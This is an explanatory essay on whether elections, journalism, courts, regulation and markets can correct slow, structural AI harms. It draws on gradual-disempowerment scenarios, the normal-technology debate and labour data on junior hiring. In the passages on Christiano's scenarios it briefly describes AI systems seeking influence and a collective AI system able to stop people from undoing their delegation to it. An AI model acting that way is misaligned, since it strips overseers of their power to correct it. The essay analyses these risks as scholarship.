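# The argument that democracies and markets will correct gradual AI harms

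## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns sudden events, such as an AI system escaping human control or a terrorist group building a biological weapon with AI help. A smaller literature describes gradual catastrophes, in which damage to work, politics, culture and public knowledge builds up over years until people can no longer undo it. A common reply is that slow damage gives society time to react. Voters, journalists, courts, regulators and customers would notice the problem, and their pressure would change laws, business conduct or the technology itself before the damage became permanent.

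*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A rise in unemployment of a few percentage points would be serious but far from meeting either definition, so the reply could be right about unemployment even if it is wrong about catastrophic risks.

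### Gradual and structural harm

A gradual harm builds up through many small changes, with no single event that marks it. Suppose that AI systems take over the drafting, checking and data entry that law firms and banks used to give to new graduates. No firm dismisses anyone, but each hires two juniors where it used to hire five, and after ten years both professions have few people who learned the work by starting with these tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how expectations can speed this up. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skill at it, and the loss of skill makes automation more likely still.

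In another example, a ministry first buys an AI system to sort benefit applications, then lets it recommend decisions, then lets it decide the simple cases, and finally keeps human staff only for appeals. Each step saves money and looks much like the one before. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same drift in law-making, where politicians keep the formal decision but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Such delegation need not be harmful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on their paper, argues that an aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what people want from it, could decide better than flawed humans, and that refusing to hand over control could itself be a grave mistake. Delegation becomes harmful when the decisions get worse for the people they affect, or when citizens lose the power to change them.

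Both examples are also structural harms, meaning that they come from the way many people and organisations use AI under given incentives, with no single faulty system or malicious user behind them. A harm can be gradual or structural without being both. One factory that leaks a chemical for twenty years does gradual harm with an obvious culprit, while a stock market can crash within minutes because many trading programs, each working as designed, react to one another. Chin links structural risk to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex and tightly coupled systems can fail through unforeseen interactions even when every part appears to work as intended. Chin adds that when several agents interact, the cause of a harm may not be traceable to any one of them.

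### The scenarios

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave an early and influential account of a slow AI catastrophe. The first part of his post says that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods and badly for other goals. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures therefore pursue measurable proxies for what people care about, and under strong optimisation the proxies diverge from the real goals. For example, a police force that aims to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them. Reform movements appear but push in the wrong directions, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a clear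 point at which people reached a consensus that things had gone wrong. The second part of the post describes a different danger, in which AI systems seek influence and then break down suddenly.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, which arrives in one abrupt event, with "accumulative" risk. Under her accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions wears down a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb harm, adapt and recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example scenario, set in 2040, manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights have each done limited damage for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and the earlier damage has left society too weak to recover. Markets crash, people who no longer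 trust any source of information turn on one another, and governments cannot coordinate a response.

Gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis by Kulveit and colleagues, does not require a trigger of this kind. They argue that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, and that the loss eventually becomes permanent, even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asked. *Position*, a version of their paper, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement about how serious the risk is and what anyone could do about it.

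Kulveit and his co-authors raise the obvious objection to their own argument: "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily", because pressures in one part of society spill over into the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use their new wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

### The reply and its five channels

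People who make the reply answer that question "yes", or at least "probably". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* phrases the reply as a question: "Can't we respond to gradual-disempowerment problems as they emerge?" The reply also resembles the normal-technology view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy and come under regulation much as electricity did.

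The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues for part of this position in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only reinforcing feedback ("positive" in systems theory), where a growing harm makes further harm more likely. They leave out corrective ("negative") feedback, where a growing harm produces pressure that reduces it. In his view, they therefore describe a society that slides towards catastrophe while its members look on. He thinks history suggests that people resist such harms, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI.

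This is good evidence that people will resist but weaker evidence that resistance will work. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He concludes that the future will branch in ways the gradual scenarios miss, some of them violent, which differs from the optimistic conclusion that harms will be corrected. Correction means a change in law, conduct or technology that stops or reverses a harm. Noticing a harm or protesting against it may lead to correction but is not itself correction.

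Pressure can turn into correction through five main channels:

- Elections let voters remove governments that tolerate a harm, and the prospect of losing office can move a government to act earlier.
- Journalism makes a harm public, so that other people and institutions have something to respond to.
- Courts let injured people claim compensation and can order a company or a ministry to stop what it is doing.
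- Regulation lets agencies set rules, inspect firms and fine them, in some cases before anyone has suffered an injury.
- Markets punish a harmful firm when customers, workers, investors or insurers take their money or labour elsewhere.

Having a way to correct harms does not mean that it works. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that states with regular, free and fair elections have had widening gaps in wealth and influence for decades, so the vote alone is a poor guarantee that citizens can hold powerful technology companies to account.

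### Four premises

For a given harm, the reply comes down to four premises.

1. People can detect the harm and trace it to its cause.
2. At least one institution with the power to act responds.
3. The remedy takes effect before the point of no return.
4. The harm does not disable the institutions that respond.

If all four premises hold, society corrects that harm. Premise 1 concerns observability, which is how far people can detect a harm, trace it to its cause and make it publicly known. Tracing is usually the harder part, and showing that a particular technology or actor caused the harm is called attribution. Premise 2 concerns responsiveness, which is how far an institution acts on a harm once people know about it.

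Premise 3 is about timing. The correction lag is the time from when people could first detect a harm to when a remedy takes effect, and the point of no return is the level of harm beyond which society can no longer undo it. If people could first detect the harm at date D, the correction lag is L, and the harm reaches the point of no return at date N, the premise says that

D + L < N.

Slow growth makes N later, which is the intuition behind the reply. But it can also make D later, since small changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs, and it can lengthen L if politicians deal with urgent matters first. The argument therefore depends on the gap between the dates. "Gradual" also doesn't have to mean decades. In the discussion under his post, Christiano conceded that the slow phase he had described might look brief to an onlooker, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive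 only shortly before a period of extremely rapid technological change.

He described the point of no return in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his scenario, people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". They may later want to reverse this, but they have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system they have built is powerful enough to stop them. Reversal could become impossible without anyone noticing when it happened.

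The example of the benefits ministry shows what each premise contributes. Suppose the ministry's AI system wrongly refuses a slowly growing share of valid disability claims. In the favourable case, a newspaper collects the refusals, a court orders a review, parliament brings back human caseworkers, and claimants get their money within three years.

Without detection, correction never starts. The refusal rate might rise by half a percentage point a year while the ministry is also tightening its eligibility rules. Each claimant sees only their own letter, and statisticians can see that refusals have risen but cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. Critics therefore attack the rules and leave the software alone.

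Now suppose the newspaper does prove its case but no institution with power responds. Most voters never claim disability benefits, the finance ministry likes the savings, and the court tells claimants to appeal one at a time. The wrongful refusals continue even though everybody who follows the news knows about them.

In a further variant, parliament does act, but not until the twelfth year. By then the experienced caseworkers have retired without training successors, and nobody outside the software supplier understands how the files fit together. Reversing this in a single ministry would probably be expensive but possible, since the state could borrow staff from elsewhere and start again. It would be irreversible only if the same thing had happened in most other institutions, leaving nowhere to borrow staff from. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about that wider case.

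Finally, the harm may weaken the institutions meant to correct it. The auditors who check the refusals use the same AI system to read the files, so it confirms its own decisions. The judges' clerks rely on it for summaries, and the newspaper has replaced the reporter who knew the subject. All of these institutions could have responded in the first year, but by the time the harm is large enough to get their attention, they no longer can. Premise 4 is that the other premises stay true while the harm grows, so it is not quite separate from them. If damage to institutions also lengthens the correction lag, each year of delay postpones the remedy further while bringing the point of no return closer.

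One strength of the argument is that it may need only one channel to work. If each of the five channels had an even chance of failing, and they failed independently, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. That figure is illustrative, and assuming independence is generous, because judges and regulators often learn of problems from the press, and a harm that nobody can trace escapes all five channels.

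### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that society will correct AI harms may mean that it will correct some of them, most of them, or all of those that could become catastrophic.

Society will almost certainly correct some harms, and the scenarios already allow for this. Christiano wrote that, for a while, people would recognise the problems, improve the measures and impose ad hoc restrictions. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk shows a zigzag line, which she explains as local recoveries within a trend towards greater fragility. Jedlička's complaint that she leaves out corrective feedback is therefore a little too strong. Because both scenarios include some successful corrections, even a long list of them does not refute either one.

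The claim that society will correct most harms is much stronger, but it still leaves room for catastrophe. Institutions will tend to correct the harms that are visible, traceable and cheap to fix, leaving the diffuse ones on which the gradual scenarios depend.

The argument rules out catastrophe only if it claims that society will correct every potentially catastrophic harm, which is a very demanding claim. Suppose there were ten such harms and society had a 95 per cent chance of correcting each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of correcting all ten would be about 60 per cent. Independence is again doubtful. If the same conditions decided every case, the chance of correcting all ten would rise towards 95 per cent, but if correction failed, it would fail for all ten harms at once.

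Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented under Christiano's post, held a view close to that last possibility. He thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks, while people who had lost the power to reverse such harms would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. On this view, whether correction succeeds depends heavily on whether the AI systems are trustworthy, which none of the five channels can guarantee.

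A weaker claim, that society corrects most such harms, can still matter a great deal. If a harm left alone has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and society corrects such harms four times out of five, the chance falls to 2 per cent. In Kasirzadeh's model, correcting lesser harms also preserves a society's resilience to shocks. Christiano saw a drawback to success, though he raised it about influence-seeking AI systems in the second part of his post, not about the slow scenario. Mitigation is expensive, and people may not manage a large response until they have had a clear warning. If they deal promptly with every small failure, they may never get a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning.

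## Who expects society to correct course, and what is their best case?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest recent case that ordinary institutions can cope with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to change society over decades, much as those did, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. They argue that people will get many chances to correct AI's harms, though they don't promise that society will correct every one.

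### Four stages, four chances to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Here are the stages, applied to the ministry that uses AI to handle disability claims:

| Stage | In the ministry | A chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers invent new techniques, such as large language models | An AI company trains a more capable model | Lawmakers require the company to disclose its safety tests |
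| Applications: firms turn the techniques into products | A supplier builds software that recommends decisions on claims | Auditors test the software on old claims before anyone buys it |
| Adoption: a person, team or organisation decides to use a product | The ministry decides which claims the software will handle | Managers start with simple claims and keep the power to switch it off |
| Diffusion: use spreads through society, and organisations, norms and laws change around it | Other ministries copy the system and retrain or dismiss staff | Parliament gives claimants a right to have a person review their case |

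On this view, benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change in society. Better methods do not remove the later stages either. For example, a ministry's lawyers still have to approve a more capable model before the ministry can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concludes that this long causal chain gives people "many points of leverage".

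In one of their examples, a late stage exposed a mistake that an earlier one missed. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. In another example, automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

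Both examples are good evidence that institutions learn from failures they notice quickly. A missed case of sepsis becomes obvious within days and a market crash within minutes, so neither shows whether institutions can learn from a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to do much to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. This is plausible when the errors cost the user money. But the ministry's wrongful refusals save it money, so it has a financial incentive not to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often neglect safety when others bear the harm, and they look to regulation to make the companies pay for it.

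### What they concede

On the normal-technology view, AI could still do a lot of gradual harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list as risks entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, the erosion of trust, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding (the gradual weakening of democratic institutions). They think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a takeover by AI, because the risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They compare these risks to the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and harsh working conditions and led to socialism in response.

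They relate this concern to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, with two differences. They worry about "the current path of capitalism", whereas her scenario depends heavily on attackers, such as the hackers who cut the power. They also consider the slow risks "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious". They give little argument for why the risks are unlikely to be existential. The Industrial Revolution shows that societies can survive great disruption and later reform, but not that they would if the disruption also damaged the means of reform. Their own list includes damage to journalism and elections, two of the five channels of correction.

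The view is limited in other ways too. Its authors describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives. Such a forecast is compatible with, say, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their account also leaves out military AI. They accept that a company could become so large that its failure might bring down civilisation, though they treat this mainly as a problem of concentrated power. The view therefore supports the claim that society will correct many harms, perhaps most, but not that it will correct every harm that could become catastrophic.

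They also say that slow regulation is already a problem, even if AI never spreads any faster. They contrast self-driving cars, where the safer companies have tended to win, with social media, where harms are hard to attribute and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

### Resilience depends on policy

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They prescribe resilience, by which they mean preparing in advance so that a harm does less damage when it comes. They borrow a scheme from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which operate before a harm appears, and liability and resilience, which operate afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the first two suit AI badly, because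 nobody can establish most of its risks before people start using it. Liability works better but is limited by uncertainty about what caused a harm.

They propose several kinds of measures. Some protect the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and a fair labour market. Others give government more technical expertise, set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers or require companies to report harmful incidents. The rest promote competition, for example by releasing open models, which anyone can download, and by having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone built one.

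The original essay presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophe. The guide adds that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, because nobody can forecast AI's social effects well. Episodes of delusion linked to chatbots, often called "AI psychosis", surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised by September 2025. If forecasts are this unreliable, they cannot do much to help societies detect harms earlier, and societies will have to watch for harms that nobody predicted.

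In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were more frank about whether governments would do any of this. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had praised their view and found it consistent with much of the economic evidence. He wrote that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as US meatpacking and coal mining did. But he asked what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor took him to think that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, such as restrictions on which models companies may release.

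They answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal government process, for instance through an emergency order. They think such measures would be costly and would not last long. Limits on nuclear weapons depend on control of enriched uranium, whereas AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around. They prefer the way people dealt with computer worms and viruses, which was to reward those who found flaws, improve browsers and make repairs faster, without limiting who could own a computer.

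Resilience is difficult because it needs a legislature that passes laws and allocates money, agencies that work together, and someone to get warnings quickly to schools, hospitals and small firms. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US federal government is not well known for competence at these tasks, and they blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the AI debate support.

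This admission makes their view much weaker as a prediction that harms will be corrected, though it still holds as a prescription, since bad government is a reason to improve government. The second premise, that an institution with power responds, now depends on a reform that its own defenders have not yet seen. The essay is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and slow harms probably make the difficulty worse. A cyberattack has a date and identifiable victims, which can force a divided legislature to act, while a steady fall in the hiring of junior staff has neither. The essay also warns that a paralysed legislature makes unilateral action by the president more tempting. Such action might stop one harm quickly but weaken the accountability on which later corrections depend.

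Their diagnosis applies only to the US federal government. In their first essay they counted about 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which became law, and described the European Union as more precautionary. Other governments might therefore act before Washington does, though the American companies that lead the market would have more reason to resist federal rules than to welcome them.

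Slow institutions also affect both sides of the timing condition. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Delays like this slow the spread of AI, which postpones the point of no return, but they also lengthen the correction lag.

These two effects need not cancel out. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues in a reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption and often bypass institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures measure different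 things, and neither shows reckless use. Still, a doctor can start using a chatbot tonight without asking anyone, while new rules for that use require a professional body or a legislature to act.

### Resistance without a guaranteed result

If governments do not act on their own, angry citizens might make them. Jedlička's critique of the gradual scenarios supports this argument. He objects that the scenarios model only reinforcing feedback, on the grounds that they leave out how people interpret a technology, organise around it and come into conflict over it.

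Interpretation comes first because people act on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička applies the same reasoning to job losses. He suggests that whom the public blames for a round of dismissals matters more politically than whether AI really caused them. This makes the first premise slightly less demanding, since a protest movement can act before economists agree on the cause. But a movement that blames the wrong cause may win a remedy that leaves the real one in place.

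People then have to organise around their beliefs. Jedlička expects those who lose work or autonomy to form movements against AI, and he notes that many will be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. He also expects others to mobilise against these movements. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and other dependent firms could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc with money, political influence and an interest in AI's continued growth. The result would differ by country. He thinks the European Union's tradition of employment protection might help it absorb the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and the public story about it.

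He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect AI itself. People might therefore act before a harm has fully arrived, which would be the most favourable case for correction. But his account gives no reason to think that case is likely. He writes that such upheavals have indeterminate outcomes, and a government that suppresses a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual-disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that the point of no return might have passed by then.

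He thinks events could go several ways, so his paper is a good objection to the view that disempowerment is inevitable, but a poor basis for expecting society to prevent it. He grants that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Kulveit and his co-authors had also briefly considered revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

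### The older theory of trial and error

The belief that societies do better by correcting small mistakes than by planning everything in advance is much older than AI. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended it in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that officials cannot compare every option or foresee every consequence. In practice they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, expect it to work only in part, and adjust. Small changes avoid serious lasting mistakes because each step resembles earlier ones whose effects are known, and because officials can often correct an error fairly quickly. Interest groups act as watchdogs for concerns that officials neglect, but Lindblom did not claim that every interest has a powerful enough watchdog, and disability claimants may well lack one.

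The philosopher Karl Popper had already applied the idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers tackle particular evils through single institutions, such as unemployment insurance, rather than rebuild society from a blueprint. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can readjust fairly easily. He thought this worked best in a democracy, because rulers who discourage criticism do not hear about their mistakes. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added that reformers should avoid changes so large and complex that they cannot attribute effects to their causes.

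Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, extended this reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a technology until someone has shown that it will do no harm. He argued that small trials expose people to unknown dangers in small doses, so they learn how to cope. He recommended preventing dangers that people understand well and relying on resilience for those they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over precaution closely resembles his.

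All three depend on errors staying small and reversible until people notice them. Gradual harms can meet this condition at every step, even though the accumulated change is large and hard to reverse. Suppose the ministry employs 1,000 caseworkers and replaces 50 of them with software each year. To reverse any one year's change, it would need to hire 50 people, and hundreds of experienced colleagues could train them. To reverse all the changes after fifteen years, it would need to hire 750 people, with only 250 caseworkers left to train them.

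Structural harms pose a further difficulty. People who start a reform or a trial want a particular result and can check whether it came about. But nobody decided that law firms should stop producing experienced lawyers, so Lindblom's officials have no failed policy to revise.

### Does AI break the analogy?

Some critics accept that societies coped with earlier technologies but deny that this tells us much about AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow diffusion but objects to the comparison with electricity. It argues that earlier technologies complemented human thinking while AI imitates it, so even a slow change could differ in kind from anything before. This matters for correction because displaced workers used to move to tasks that machines could not do, and so kept their wages and their power to strike.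 If AI could also do the new tasks, workers would lose much of that bargaining power.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives further reasons why AI could differ from earlier automation, including its global scale and its importance to national security. He explores a case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and also considers a future of great abundance possible.

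The AI Futures Project thinks AI will differ from past technologies mainly because AI systems will improve AI. In 2025 it expected this self-reinforcing loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that arguments from past technologies would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in things like access, law and the need for real-world experience, so a better design would not remove them. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

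Some mainstream economists also worry about the analogy. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a statement warning that the transformation could exceed the Industrial Revolution and unfold far more rapidly, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). The signatories ask policymakers and others to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed" to steer AI, the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports. This request suggests that they don't think existing institutions are sufficient.

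The two camps in the original dispute disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), both agree that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Both want mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

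The statement does not cover inequality, the loss of trust or democratic decline. Its one principle that bears on gradual harm is that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. That rule would forbid the ministry's software from deciding claims alone, but it would still allow a caseworker to approve the software's recommendations all day without reading the files.

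## Can slow AI harms be seen and traced to their cause?

The first premise, observability, involves detecting a change, attributing it to AI and making it common knowledge. Common knowledge means that people know about the harm and know that others know too, so a politician who raises it can expect support.

People can complete one step and still fail at the next. In the benefits ministry example, statisticians could detect the rise in refusals but not identify its cause. In another version, the supplier's engineers might trace the refusals to the software, but a confidentiality clause would stop them from telling anyone. The steps can also happen out of order, for example if claimants all blame the software before anyone has checked whether it is at fault.

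Economists have studied one possible slow harm in unusual detail: the loss of entry-level jobs for young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

### A 19 per cent gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up a job's tasks. Then they compare employment in each group, by age, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

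Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The headline figure of 19 per cent measures the gap between these groups rather than the fall in employment. For every 100 workers in 2022, the exposed jobs now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had also grown by 10 per cent. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

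Total employment figures would not have revealed this, because employment grew by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample. Layoff figures would not have revealed it either, because young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers. Like the law firms that now take on two juniors instead of five, these employers did nothing on any particular day that a journalist could report.

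Among the youngest workers, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed jobs is clear in ADP's records but less clear in the country as a whole. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from chance. The comparable gap in ADP's records was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy.

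*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on administrative records, supports the ADP result. It finds that, after statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. The fall in white-collar work is therefore fairly well established, but its size across the economy is not.

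### Remote work as a rival explanation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think that remote work may have caused much of it. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so a firm that goes remote has a reason to prefer experienced staff. Remote work also spread through largely the same occupations as AI. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by remote-work exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who measure only one may therefore attribute the effects of both to it.

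Lambert and Schindler test this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In one of their main comparisons, looking at AI exposure alone, they estimate that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed had a junior share of new hires 1.34 percentage points lower after 2022 than it would otherwise have had. When they include exposure to remote work as well, the AI estimate shrinks to 0.41 points, while the remote-work estimate falls only from 1.69 to 1.42.

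Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later moved away from junior hiring by about 0.7 to 1.2 points, compared with firms whose mix of occupations gave them similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They could not run the same test for AI, because nobody had comparable data on which firms had adopted it. Temple University (2026) reports a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

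The timing gives some further support to remote work as an explanation. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the junior share of hiring was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that part of the fall. But a good part of the fall came later. Lambert and Schindler describe a dip in 2020 and 2021, then a sharper drop from late 2022 that took the share 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. That date is consistent with AI being the cause, but the speed is surprising, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months.

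Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they ran a test as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. In their own analysis, allowing for remote work reduces the growth gap between the most and least exposed jobs only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two teams may disagree because one uses payroll records and the other mostly online career profiles, or because one defines juniors by age and the other by job title and work history.

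Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 17.9-point gap falls to 9.1 points and is only weakly significant. They cannot determine from their data why it shrinks. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may do best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

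The pandemic also makes the cause harder to trace, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020. Of the roughly 30-point relative decline since then, about 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took these occupations below their pre-boom level, which a return to normal would not explain.

### Did graduate unemployment rise?

If AI were keeping graduates from finding any work, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied June, July and August 2026 because graduate unemployment is especially high in summer, and because 2026 might be the first year enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear.

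They found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young workers who had no degree. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more available.

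This finding is compatible with the 19 per cent gap, because unemployment doesn't measure which occupations people work in. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. In ADP's sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates so far, but it is little evidence of whether they are getting jobs that would teach them a profession.

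Evidence from firms' spending seems to favour the sceptics. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. But fast-growing firms can afford more software and more staff, so their growth may explain both the AI spending and the hiring.

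On this evidence, AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level white-collar jobs, but nobody has established how much.

### What data would settle it?

The ideal data set for Brynjolfsson and colleagues would cover every job in the country, be updated often, and record each worker's age and occupation. It would show whether the gap exists beyond ADP's clients or whether young people found similar jobs at firms outside the sample. But it would not establish the cause, because an exposure rating describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it.

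Researchers would also need to know when each firm adopted AI and remote work, how much it used each, and for which tasks. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall at firms that adopted AI but kept everyone in the office. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should fall at remote firms that used little AI. Firms' reasons for adopting either may also affect their hiring, so a better test would use a change they did not choose, such as a supplier turning on an AI feature for its customers in random order.

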